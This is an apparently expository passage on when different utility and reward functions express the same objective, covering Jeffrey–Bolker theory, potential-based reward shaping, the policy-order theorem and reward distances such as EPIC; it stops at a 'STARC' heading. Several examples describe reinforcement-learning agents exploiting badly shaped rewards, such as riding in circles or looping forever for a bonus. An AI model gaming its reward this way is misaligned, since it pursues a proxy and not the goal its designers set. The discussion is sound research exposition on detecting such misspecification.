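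Tsakas's own solution works even when the agent can't influence anything. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial with a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo. Suppose also that once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he took. Her bets on whether he took the drug, conditional on whether he recovers, then reveal her beliefs without being distorted by her feelings about his health. Say she gives an 80% chance that he took the drug if he recovers, and 40% if he doesn't. Her overall probability of recovery must then be 0.25, because 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. The chance that he took the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, so his chance of recovery given the placebo is 0.05/0.5, or 10%. That was also her belief before the trial, since she expects the placebo to have no effect. Her choices can't confirm that she is indifferent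 between drug and placebo once she knows the result, but this is much easier to believe than that she is indifferent to her husband's recovery.

Other methods use hypothetical choices. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, require an agent's actual preferences to be consistent with those it would have if the states had some stipulated probabilities. Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, object that the stipulated probabilities are arbitrary, so the method doesn't guarantee a unique answer. They show that an earlier system by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises that system, using a second set of preferences over lotteries in which each prize is paired with a state, such as "$100 and he recovers".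 Eliciting these preferences amounts to asking how much the agent cares about the states themselves, which bets don't reveal.

In *Bayesian Identification*, Lu (2019) avoids hypothetical questions by using choices that vary randomly. He shows that an agent's choice frequencies under two levels of information, one strictly more informative than the other, identify both its beliefs and its state-dependent utilities. Tsakas considers this method promising but notes that it may need a lot of data.

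### When there are no final outcomes

Savage's theory assumes a clean division between outcomes, which the agent values, and states, about which it has beliefs. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory without this division, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. In their theory an agent ranks propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends", an example that Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, borrows from Savage. The utility of a proposition, which Jeffrey called its desirability, is an average over the ways it could be true. If A and B can't both be true,

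U(A or B) = [P(A) · U(A) + P(B) · U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Say a swim without cramp has desirability 10 and a swim with cramp −30. At a 5% chance of cramp, the swim has desirability 8. At a 20% chance it drops to 2, and someone who values an afternoon at home at 5 now stays in. The swim has become less desirable only because a belief changed. Describing the outcomes in more detail doesn't remove this dependence on belief, because the desirability of a swim with cramp depends in turn on how likely it is to end in drowning. Bolker assumes that every proposition divides further in this way, so desirability depends on belief at every level of detail.

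Preferences over propositions determine less than preferences over Savage's acts. Bolker proved that two pairs, P with U and P′ with U′, represent the same preferences if and only if there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

U′(A) = (a · U(A) + b) / (c · U(A) + d)

P′(A) = P(A) · (c · U(A) + d)

for every proposition A that isn't a contradiction. The numbers must satisfy ad − bc > 0 and c · U(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition that is certainly true, and c · U(A) + d must be positive for every A. The formula for U′ is a fractional linear transformation.

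These changes preserve the preferences. Since ad − bc is positive, U′ rises whenever U does, so the ranking stays the same. The other conditions keep the probabilities positive and make them sum to 1. P and P · U are both additive across mutually exclusive propositions, so P′, which equals c · P · U + d · P, and P′ · U′, which equals a · P · U + b · P, are additive too. U′ is therefore still a probability-weighted average, with P′ now supplying the weights.

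For example, suppose that exactly one of three propositions is true, and that the desirability of each doesn't depend on how it is true. With a = 1.5, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, the transformation gives the following.

| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Neutral | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.4 | −1 | 0.2 | −3 |
| Good or neutral | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
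| Neutral or bad | 0.6 | −0.67 | 0.4 | −1.5 |
| Good or bad | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The ranking is the same in both versions. In the original, the good and bad results are equally likely and equally far from neutral. After the transformation, the agent considers the good result three times as likely as the bad one, and the bad one is three times as far from neutral. Any c between −1 and 1 would give the same ranking, so the probability of the good result could be anything between 0 and 0.8.

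Broome traces this freedom to the gambles Jeffrey leaves out. Other theories require the agent to have preferences over prospects such as "fine weather tomorrow if this coin lands heads", although no coin toss can determine the weather. In Jeffrey's theory, propositions keep the probabilities the agent gives them, so there are fewer preferences from which to work out P and U.

When U has neither an upper nor a lower bound, c must be 0. If c were positive, a sufficiently undesirable proposition would make c · U(A) + d negative, and if c were negative, a sufficiently desirable one would. With c equal to 0, d is 1, so the probabilities are fixed and U′ = aU + b, the ordinary affine rule. But it is hard to tell whether an agent's preferences make U unbounded in both directions. Having no best and no worst proposition is necessary but not enough, and Broome finds Jeffrey's exact condition hard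 to grasp intuitively.

Another way to restore uniqueness is to ask the agent which of two propositions it considers more likely. A mathematical result cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy implies that two different probability functions for the same Jeffrey–Bolker preferences can't agree on all such comparisons. In the table, "good" and "bad" are equally likely under P but not under P′.

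Even with P and U fixed, learning can appear to change values when only the scale has moved. A common convention gives the certainly true proposition T a desirability of 0. Suppose the agent in the table, using P and U, learns that the bad result won't happen. T now has a desirability of 0.67, and shifting the scale to return T to 0 lowers the desirability of "good" from 1 to 0.33. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that learning can't in general preserve both the agent's basic values and a zero for T, and he warns against drawing substantive conclusions from the choice of scale.

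### What a change in preferences can show

Some changes in preference do reveal a change of values. In Savage's framework, a new belief about the states multiplies the weight on every outcome in a given state by the same factor, so it can't change how the agent ranks outcomes within that state. If the delivery agent used to prefer blankets to fuel as a prize it receives only if it snows, and now prefers fuel, a new probability of snow can't explain the change. This inference requires the states to cover every fact that affects the value of the prizes. Otherwise, the agent may just have learned that its heater works.

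A shift in how much an agent stakes on one state against another could come from a change in beliefs or a change in values. Suppose the wife in Tsakas's example becomes willing to pay up to $20,000 for the same insurance. The break-even ratio of premium to net payout has risen from 10/90 to 20/80, a factor of 2.25. The odds she gives to continued paralysis may have risen by that factor, or her beliefs may be the same and money if he stays paralyzed may now matter 2.25 times as much to her relative to money if he recovers.

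An agent's beliefs and values can both change while its preferences stay the same. The 50–50 agent and the 80–20 agent could be one agent in January and June, grown more confident of clear weather and more concerned about what it has when it snows. It would make the same bets at both dates. New evidence wouldn't expose the difference either, provided the agent interprets it the same way both times. Suppose a weather report is twice as likely to appear before snow as before clear weather. By Bayes' rule, the report raises the chance of snow from 0.5 to 2/3 under the January beliefs, and from 0.2 to 1/3 under the June ones. The three acts in the table then have expected utilities of 3.33, 5.33 and 6 in the January version, and 4.17, 6.67 and 7.5 in the June version. Each June figure is 1.25 times its January counterpart, so the ranking is the same. But if the agent gained some control over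 the weather, the June version, unlike the January version, would be willing to pay for snow while holding the sure payment.

The January and June versions therefore have the same objective for predicting bets on the weather, but not for predicting what the agent would do with that control. If a program stores its probabilities and utilities separately, a developer can compare each with its earlier version. If the developer can see only the program's choices, attributing a change to beliefs or to values requires an assumption that the choices can't confirm. Inferring rewards from behaviour similarly requires an assumption about how well the agent plans.

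## Changes to a reward function that leave behaviour unchanged

A utility function over outcomes can change only its zero point and unit without becoming a different objective. A reward function can change in more ways because it spreads the value of a course of events over many steps. An agent that plans ahead cares only about the discounted total, so some reward can move from one step to another without affecting any choice.

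The best-known result on such changes came from attempts to speed up learning. An agent that receives a reward only at the end of a long task learns slowly, so developers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm tried this with an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

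Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, uses a simple example in which a row of four positions leads to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the agent also gets a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it collects more reward by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for every step away from the goal fixes this, because the round trip then gives −2, as it did before the bonus.

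### Potential shaping

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell generalised this remedy. Their method gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following term to the reward for each step:

F(s, a, s′) = gamma · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and gives up the potential of the state it leaves. Over a course of events that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms contribute

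[gamma · Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + gamma · [gamma · Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + gamma² · [gamma · Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

to the return. The term gamma · Φ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does gamma² · Φ(s₂). After n steps, everything has cancelled except gammaⁿ · Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Mathematicians call a sum that collapses in this way a telescoping sum. If gamma is below 1 and there are finitely many states, gammaⁿ · Φ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀).

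The total therefore depends only on where the agent starts. The expected return of every policy falls by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states, so the best policies stay the best. The order of all the policies and the exact gaps between their expected returns also stay the same.

The same cancellation works from any later point. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action there and then following a given policy. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so it never changes which action is best in that state.

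The table applies this to the two routes from the first section, with gamma at 0.9. R is the original reward function.

| Reward function | Direct road | First leg | Second leg | Return, direct | Return, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.35 |
| R shaped with Φ = 2 at the halfway state, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 1.8 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.35 |
| R with a bare bonus of 1.8 for entering the halfway state | 1 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1 | 3.15 |
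| R shaped with Φ = 1.35 at the start, 1.5 halfway, 0 at the end | −0.35 | 0 | 0 | −0.35 | 0 |

With Φ = 2 at the halfway state, shaping adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on entering it and −2 on leaving. The −2 comes one step later, so its discounted value at the start is −1.8, and the two terms sum to zero.

No later deduction cancels the bare bonus. This doesn't change the best route in the table, because the halfway route was already better. But suppose there is also a road back from the halfway state to the start, with a reward of 0. An agent with the bare bonus can now collect 1.8 on its first step, its third, its fifth and so on, for a return of 1.8/(1 − 0.81), or about 9.47. That beats the 3.15 for finishing the journey, so the agent never finishes. Under potential shaping, the agent loses 2 each time it leaves the halfway state, so going round forever returns 0, which is less than the 1.35 it still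 gets for finishing.

In the last row of the table, each state's potential is the best expected return available from it under R. The best route now earns 0 at every step, and the direct road immediately earns −0.35, the amount by which its return falls short of the best route's. Klassen points out that this kind of potential makes learning easy, since the agent no longer has to look ahead. The rewards (−0.35, 0, 0) express the same objective as (1, 0, 1.5), though this is not obvious from the numbers.

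Shaping may change how fast an agent learns without changing its goal. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner can get the same effect without any added reward by using the potentials to set its initial Q-value estimates. This learner then makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards, and the two behave indistinguishably under a broad class of rules for choosing actions.

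### Tasks that end

Adding a constant to a reward function can change which behaviour is best, even though adding one to a utility function does not. Suppose we subtract 1 from all three rewards in the two-route world. The direct road now returns 0, and the halfway route returns −1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.55. The direct road has become better because an agent that takes it loses 1 only once, while an agent on the halfway route has 1 subtracted from both of its rewards.

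If the penalty continued at every step after arrival, each route would lose 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. The returns would be −9 and −8.65, so the halfway route would still be better. The constant would then be a form of potential shaping because, as Gleave and colleagues note, adding c to every reward is the same as giving every state the potential c/(gamma − 1), which is 10 when c is −1 and gamma is 0.9. The reversal happens because rewards stop when the agent arrives, so the end state's potential of 10 is never subtracted from the return.

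*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual remedy of setting the potential to 0 at every state where the task ends. It also shows that a loop can earn shaping reward, contrary to a common claim. With a potential of −10 everywhere, for example, each step of a loop earns an extra 1. Looping still gives no advantage in a task that never ends, because every policy collects the same discounted total of 10 in shaping reward.

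Two reward functions that differ by a constant express the same objective for a system that runs indefinitely, but they may not for one whose tasks end after different numbers of steps.

### Why no other added term is always safe

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any added term that is not potential shaping changes the best policies for some reward function and some transition probabilities. Gleave and colleagues state this more strongly, saying that the old and new sets of best policies have no policy in common.

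At least in tasks that end, if adding F never changes the best policy, whatever the original rewards and transition probabilities, then F must have the same discounted total along every route from a given state s to the end. If F had a larger total along one route than another, we could choose original rewards that made the first route worse by less than the difference, and adding F would make it better. For example, the bare bonus gives 1.8 to the halfway route and nothing to the direct road. If the direct road had a reward of 2, it would be better by 0.65 without the bonus, but the halfway route would be better by 1.15 with it.

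Let T(s) be the total that F contributes along every route from s to the end. A route that begins with a step from s to s′ collects F(s, a, s′) + gamma · T(s′), which must equal T(s). Rearranging gives

F(s, a, s′) = T(s) − gamma · T(s′),

which is potential shaping with Φ = −T.

The converse applies only to an added term that must be safe for every reward function in every environment. When the reward function and environment are known, many other changes are harmless. For example, the bare bonus was harmless before the agent had a road back.

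According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that potentials can also vary over time. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any reward into a potential that also depends on the action, but Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion can alter the best policy. An action-dependent potential shifts the Q-values of different actions by different amounts. In the two-route world, the direct road and the halfway route start with Q-values of 1 and 1.35. If their potentials are 0 and 0.5, the shifted values are 1 and 0.85, so an agent that picks the higher value wrongly takes the direct road. To avoid this, the agent must add the potentials back before it chooses. Behboudian and colleagues instead reduce the shaping rewards to zero during training.

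### Scaling and successor redistribution

Two other operations also preserve the policy order. One is positive scaling, the multiplication by a positive constant described in the first section.

The other, successor redistribution, applies when an action can lead to more than one next state. An agent chooses its action before it knows which state will follow, so its expected return depends only on the average reward for that action in that state. Raising the reward for one possible next state and lowering it for another makes no difference if the average stays the same.

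Suppose the second leg of the halfway route reaches the end with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in a ditch, with no further reward in either case. A reward of 1.5 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of 2 for arriving and −0.5 for the ditch, because 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.5. The halfway route's expected return therefore stays at 1.35, and the agent makes the same choice. The two reward functions on the slippery grid in the first section also differ in how they divide the same average reward among outcomes.

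Successor redistribution also allows a step with probability zero to have any reward, because that reward doesn't enter the average. This matters when the environment changes.

The operation is harmless only if the agent maximises expected return. With the redistributed rewards, the halfway route returns 1.8 on a successful journey and −0.45 on a failed one, whereas both used to return 1.35. An agent that tries to avoid bad results might now take the direct road.

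### The policy-order theorem

Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and successor redistribution. The shaping must use the environment's discount factor, and the redistribution must use its transition probabilities. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state.

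The proof represents each policy by its visit counts. The visit count for a state and action is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the average reward for that state and action. In the two-route world, a policy that takes the halfway route with probability q has visit counts of 1 − q for the direct road, q for the first leg of the halfway route and 0.9q for the second. Its expected return under R is (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0 + 0.9q × 1.5.

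Now suppose two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under each. Both are linear in the visit counts, and policies can vary their action probabilities continuously. Under these conditions, the rankings can agree only if

J₁(π) = a · J₂(π) + b

for some positive a and some constant b. This is the affine rule for utility functions again, with policies in place of lotteries. Scaling the second reward function by a, and then giving every starting state a potential of −b and every other state a potential of 0, makes the two expected returns equal for every policy.

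Skalse and Abate count dimensions to show that reward functions with equal expected returns differ only by shaping and redistribution. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, there are 40 average rewards. The visit counts of all policies span 31 dimensions, so the average rewards can vary in the other 9 without affecting any policy's expected return. Potential functions that average zero over the starting states also span 9 dimensions, so shaping accounts for all of this variation. Any remaining difference does not change the average rewards, so it is successor redistribution by definition.

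### How much has to stay the same

The policy order is one of several things we might want to preserve. In their study of invariances, Skalse and colleagues worked out the rules for many of the others but left the policy order to later work. The table lists the requirements from strictest to loosest, for a fixed environment in which the agent can reach every state.

| What must stay the same | Potential shaping | Positive scaling | Successor redistribution | Anything else |
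|---|---|---|---|---|
| The return of every possible course of events | only if Φ is 0 at every starting state | no | only for impossible steps | no |
| The action probabilities of a noisy agent | yes | no | yes | no |
| The policy order | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The set of best policies | yes | yes | yes | any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |

**Exact returns.** Shaping lowers the return of each course of events by the potential of its starting state, so returns stay the same only if that potential is zero. If every starting state has the same non-zero potential, all returns shift by one constant. Skalse and colleagues show that such shifts, together with positive scaling, correspond exactly to the positive affine transformations of the return. So if an agent can compare arbitrary lotteries over courses of events, the von Neumann–Morgenstern rule applies directly.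 Successor redistribution is then no longer harmless, because the agent could compare a journey that ends in the ditch with one that doesn't, even though no policy in the environment lets it choose between them.

**Noisy agents.** A perfect maximiser takes the best action, however small its advantage. A Boltzmann-rational agent, a common model of imperfect choice, takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. Its probability of taking an action is proportional to exp(beta · Q), where Q is the action's Q-value under the best policy. A higher beta means less noise.

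In the two-route world, the Q-values at the start are 1 and 1.35. With beta at 1, the noisy agent takes the halfway route with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.35)), or about 59%. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 widens the gap from 0.35 to 3.5 and raises this probability to about 97%. A perfect maximiser would take the halfway route every time in both cases. Shaping does not change the noisy agent's choices, because it shifts both Q-values by the same amount.

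Multiplying the rewards by 10 has exactly the same effect on a Boltzmann-rational agent as multiplying its rationality parameter, beta, by 10. If the agent's choices become more consistent, it may care more about the result or make fewer mistakes, and we can't tell which from the choice probabilities alone. If beta is known, we can calculate the gap between two actions' Q-values by dividing the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities by beta. Scaling the rewards is therefore not an invariance here, because it changes the choice probabilities when beta is fixed.

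Scaling also matters for an agent that maximises return plus a bonus for keeping its action probabilities spread out. Its objective is a sum of two terms, like the sums of utilities in the second section, so multiplying the rewards by 10 without changing the bonus has the same effect as dividing the weight on the bonus by 10. When there is only one decision to make, as in the two-route world, this agent has the same action probabilities as the Boltzmann-rational one if the weight on the bonus is 1/beta.

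*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) points out that if two reward functions give a noisy agent the same action probabilities, at a known and fixed level of noise, they also rank all policies the same way. This is because only shaping and redistribution preserve the action probabilities, and both also preserve the policy order.

Two reward functions can rank an agent's destinations identically but rank its policies differently, because policies can be random. Similarly, two utility functions can agree on outcomes but disagree on lotteries. Suppose an agent can go to A, B or C, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1. Going to B is then exactly as good as tossing a coin between A and C. If the reward for B rises to 2.9, the order of the destinations stays the same, but going to B becomes better than the coin toss. No combination of the three operations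 produces this change.

**The best policies.** Preserving only the best policies allows much larger changes. Skalse and colleagues describe all of them with a function Ψ that gives each state a new value. The new rewards must satisfy

average of [R₂(s, a, s′) + gamma · Ψ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action was among the best under the old rewards. In other words, we can choose the new values freely, provided that the actions that used to be best achieve them and all other actions fall short. How far short they fall doesn't matter.

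Two reward functions can have the same best policies but rank other policies differently. In Gleave and colleagues' A, B, C example, the agent wrongly ranks C above B, but the error shows only when A is unreachable. If the rewards for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1 for the user and 3, 1 and 2 for the agent, going to A is best under both, so the reward functions pass the test for the same best policies. They fail the test for the same policy order because shaping adds the same amount to all three options and positive scaling never changes their order.

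### When the environment changes

Requiring the same policy order would have revealed the problem with A, B and C, but this requirement also depends on the environment. Skalse and Abate's theorem holds for a fixed set of transition probabilities and a fixed discount factor. The three operations don't involve the starting states, so two reward functions that rank policies the same way still do if the agent starts somewhere else. Changing the transition probabilities can make the rankings differ, and so can changing the discount factor, because shaping that cancels at one value of gamma leaves a remainder at another.

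Of the three operations, successor redistribution is the most sensitive to changes in the transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function can match another under the old probabilities, yet have any average reward at all for each state and action whose probabilities have changed. Suppose the chance of the ditch on the second leg rises from 0.2 to 0.3. A reward function that gives 24.5 for arriving and −90.5 for the ditch averaged 0.8 × 24.5 − 0.2 × 90.5 = 1.5 before the change, and now averages 0.7 × 24.5 − 0.3 × 90.5 = −10. A reward function that gives 1.5 for either outcome still averages 1.5. The two were interchangeable before the change, but now an agent with the first avoids the halfway route while an agent with the second takes it.

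The general proof works the same way. Fixing the average reward under the old and new probabilities gives two linear equations for the rewards. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution.

These numbers are extreme, and a developer who knew that rewards were moderate could rule them out. Skalse and Abate expect that small changes in the environment will usually produce similar rankings, but their theorem doesn't guarantee it. Another way to limit the problem is to let rewards depend only on the state and action, not the next state, which rules out redistribution on its own. But the theorem still allows adding the average of gamma · Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each state and action. That average depends on the transition probabilities, so a term that cancels in one environment may not cancel in another.

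Potential shaping that includes the next state leaves behaviour unchanged under any transition probabilities, but only if it also applies to steps that are currently impossible. Suppose the barrier from the first section closes the second leg, so that an agent at the halfway state has to stay there. With Φ = 2 at the halfway state, shaping gives 1.8 for entering it and 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 for every step spent there. The discounted penalties for staying add up to −1.8, so going to the halfway state returns 0, as it does under R.

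A developer might have stored only the three shaped rewards, 1, 1.8 and −0.5, because staying at the halfway state was impossible at the time. If the program gives 0 for any other step, an agent that meets the barrier goes to the halfway state for a reward of 1.8 instead of taking the direct road. Before the barrier went up, this reward function ranked every policy exactly as R did.

The same omission explains the reward function from the first section that gave 1 on the direct road, 1.2 on the first leg and 0.5 on the second. Multiplying R by 13/7 and shaping it with potentials of 6/7 at the start and 16/7 at the halfway state produces these three rewards. Proper shaping would also have subtracted about 0.23 for each step spent at the halfway state, which would have kept the agent on the direct road once the barrier was up.

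Two reward functions can rank policies the same way under all transition probabilities even if shaping and scaling cannot turn one into the other. Skalse and Abate give an example in which both functions reward only one action in one state. The first gives 1 if the agent then stays in that state and 0.5 if it moves to another, and the second swaps the two numbers. The average reward for the action is positive under both functions, whatever the transition probabilities, so both rank policies by how often they take it, with earlier occasions counting for more.

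This doesn't contradict the 1999 converse, which concerns an added term that must be safe for every original reward function. The difference between these two functions is safe only because no other action earns anything. If another action in the same state earned 0.75, a perfect maximiser that expected to remain in that state would prefer the original action under the first function and the other action under the second.

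## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Exact equivalence is too strict a test for reward functions learned by a neural network. If a developer trains a reward model twice on the same data, with different random starting values, the two versions will score almost every step slightly differently. Shaping, scaling and successor redistribution will almost never account for those differences exactly, so the two versions are different objectives under the policy-order theorem. A reward model and its negative are also different objectives under the theorem, and a developer needs to distinguish that case from two models that differ only slightly.

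Two reward functions can be compared by training an agent on each and comparing what the agents do. Gleave and colleagues object that this is slow, and that a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward function. A good result may also hide errors that only matter in another environment, as with the agent that ranked A first, C second and B last. Their method, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares the reward functions directly. EPIC first converts each function to a canonical form, so that functions differing only by certain harmless operations become the same apart from scale. It then divides out the scale and measures the remaining difference. Later distances use much the same steps.

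The result is a pseudometric. Equivalent functions are at distance zero, the distance is the same in both directions, and the distance between two functions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Total drift over a series of updates is therefore at most the sum of the distances between successive versions. That sum can be larger than the actual drift, so it is better to compare each new version with the original.

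### EPIC

EPIC removes differences between reward functions that come from potential shaping and positive scaling. It does not remove differences that come from successor redistribution, because that operation depends on the environment's transition probabilities and EPIC is meant to work without them.

The canonical form uses randomly generated steps. From a state s, pick an action at random and a landing state at random, whether or not the environment allows that step. Let M(s) be the average reward for such steps out of s, and let m be the average of M over randomly chosen states. The canonical reward is

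C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + gamma · M(s′) − M(s) − gamma · m.

The two middle terms are potential shaping with M as the potential, and they cancel any shaping already in R. Suppose we shape R with a potential Φ whose average is φ. This adds gamma · Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term. It also changes M(s) by gamma · φ − Φ(s), the average shaping added on a random step out of s. So gamma · M(s′) contributes −gamma · Φ(s′), and −M(s) contributes +Φ(s), which removes the shaping from the first term. The last term cancels the remaining constants.

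EPIC then draws steps from a chosen "coverage distribution" and calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards on those steps. Correlation ignores scale, so no separate division is needed. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 1 for exact opposites and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones.

This is easy to do by hand for a problem with one state. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between actions A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and always returns to the same state. M(s) and m are both the average reward, so the canonical form is the reward minus its average. The table gives each action the same weight.

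| Reward function | Rewards for A, B, C | Canonical form | Correlation with x | EPIC distance from x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.467, 0.067, −0.533 | 1 | 0 |
| 10x − 3 | 7, 3, −3 | 4.667, 0.667, −5.333 | 1 | 0 |
| x² | 1, 0.36, 0 | 0.547, −0.093, −0.453 | 0.962 | 0.14 |
| −x | −1, −0.6, 0 | −0.467, −0.067, 0.533 | −1 | 1 |

For the numbers from the section on utility functions, EPIC gives 10x − 3 a distance of zero and x² a positive distance, consistent with the affine rule.

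EPIC can also distinguish between reward functions that share a best policy. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, set on a three-by-three grid, one function makes a path attractive and the other puts a cliff beside it. The same policy is best under both if the agent always moves where it intends, but the cliff makes a detour worthwhile if the agent sometimes slips. The EPIC distance between the two functions is 0.27.

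### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Suppose an agent follows the best policy for R₂ when R₁ is the true reward function. Gleave and colleagues prove that its regret, the expected return it loses by R₁'s measure, is at most

16 · K · ‖R₁‖ · D / (1 − gamma),

where ‖R₁‖ is the L2 norm of R₁. The number K describes how well the coverage distribution matches what the agents do. At every point in time, the best policies for R₁ and R₂ may make any given step at most K times as often as that step appears in the coverage distribution. If a best policy always makes a step that supplies only 1% of the test data, K is at least 100. If the test data omits the step altogether, no K is large enough and the theorem doesn't apply.

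With finitely many states and actions, sampling all steps equally often guarantees that K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions. For 100 states and 4 actions, that is 40,000. Leaving out steps that can't happen makes K smaller.

The guarantee holds for any transition probabilities, and regret goes to zero as D does. At moderate distances, the bound may be uninformative. For x and x² in the table, K is 3. With gamma at 0.9, the bound is above 40, even though no policy can lose more than 10 in this problem. The actual regret is 0, because both functions make A the best action.

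### Testing EPIC on learned rewards

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two simpler distances, one that correlates the returns of whole episodes and one that searches for the closest pair of equivalent functions. In a task where an agent moves along a line towards the origin, EPIC put equivalent reward functions less than 0.001 apart, while the other methods gave distances of 0.56 and 0.58 for a pair of equivalent functions. The search took 31 hours, and a rough EPIC estimate took 17 seconds.

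Their main test used a maze where an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. They trained four reward models on artificial data generated from the true reward. One learned from reward labels, one learned from comparisons between trajectories, and two used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers rewards from demonstrations. They also wrote a "mirage" reward by hand, which matches the true reward except near one remote state, where it is higher than at the goal. They measured each function's distance from the true reward on three kinds of test data, then trained new agents on each function in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

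| Reward function | Distance, random behaviour | Distance, expert behaviour | Distance, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
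| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned reward models, EPIC distance was a good predictor of how well the resulting agents performed. Models within 0.1 of the true reward produced good agents in both mazes, and the two distant models produced bad agents. EPIC ranked the four models in the same order on all three kinds of data.

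On expert behaviour, however, the measured distance between the mirage reward and the true reward was no larger than the true reward's distance from itself, yet agents trained on the mirage reward did terribly. Experts never go near the mirage, so their data contains no steps on which the two functions differ. Random behaviour reached it occasionally. The distance was large only on the mixture, in which the expert gets the agent round the wall and random moves then take it off course. The same could happen with a reward model that a developer updates every month. If an update changes scores only in situations missing from the test data, the measured drift will be close to zero.

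### Opposite objectives at a tiny distance

More test data doesn't fix every problem with EPIC. For example, an agent in one of two rooms can stay or switch rooms, and always succeeds. One reward function gives 1 for staying and 0 for switching, while the other gives 0 for staying and 1 for switching, so they rank all policies in opposite orders. Both also give 100 for an impossible step, in which the agent chooses to stay but lands in the other room. If EPIC weights all steps equally, the shared 100s dominate the correlation, which is 0.9999, and the distance is only 0.008.

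Skalse and colleagues call EPIC unsound for this reason, even though it has a regret bound. The bound is proportional to ‖R₁‖, which the impossible rewards inflate. If the agent always starts in the same room, the bound is over 50/(1 − gamma), but the most any policy can lose is 1/(1 − gamma), so the bound is true but uninformative. Skalse and colleagues argue that regret should be compared with the gap between the best and worst expected returns, because that gap is the most a policy can lose.

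Leaving impossible steps out of the coverage distribution would correct the distance in this example to 1. But when an action can have several results, successor redistribution can also put large rewards and penalties on possible steps, and these can hide a real disagreement too. Skalse and colleagues prove that such pairs of reward functions exist in every environment.

EPIC can also separate reward functions that are equivalent. The previous section ended with two reward functions that reward only one action and rank all policies the same way under any transition probabilities. With two states, two actions, a gamma of 0.9 and equal weights, the EPIC distance between them is 0.36. In these examples, the equivalent pair is more than forty times as far apart as the opposite pair.

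*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) tried to deal with impossible steps by using the transition probabilities. Its distance, DARD, samples next states only from those that can follow a given state and action, so it avoids testing a learned function far from its training data. This assumes that the environment will stay much the same after deployment. DARD can still include impossible steps, because the last term in its canonical form averages the rewards for going from a successor of s to a successor of s′, which the environment may not allow. Skalse and colleagues give an example in which the agent goes round three states in a fixed cycle and earns nothing whatever it does. All policies are equally good, but two reward functions that differ on impossible steps are still a positive distance apart. The paper also gave no regret bound for DARD.

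### STARC
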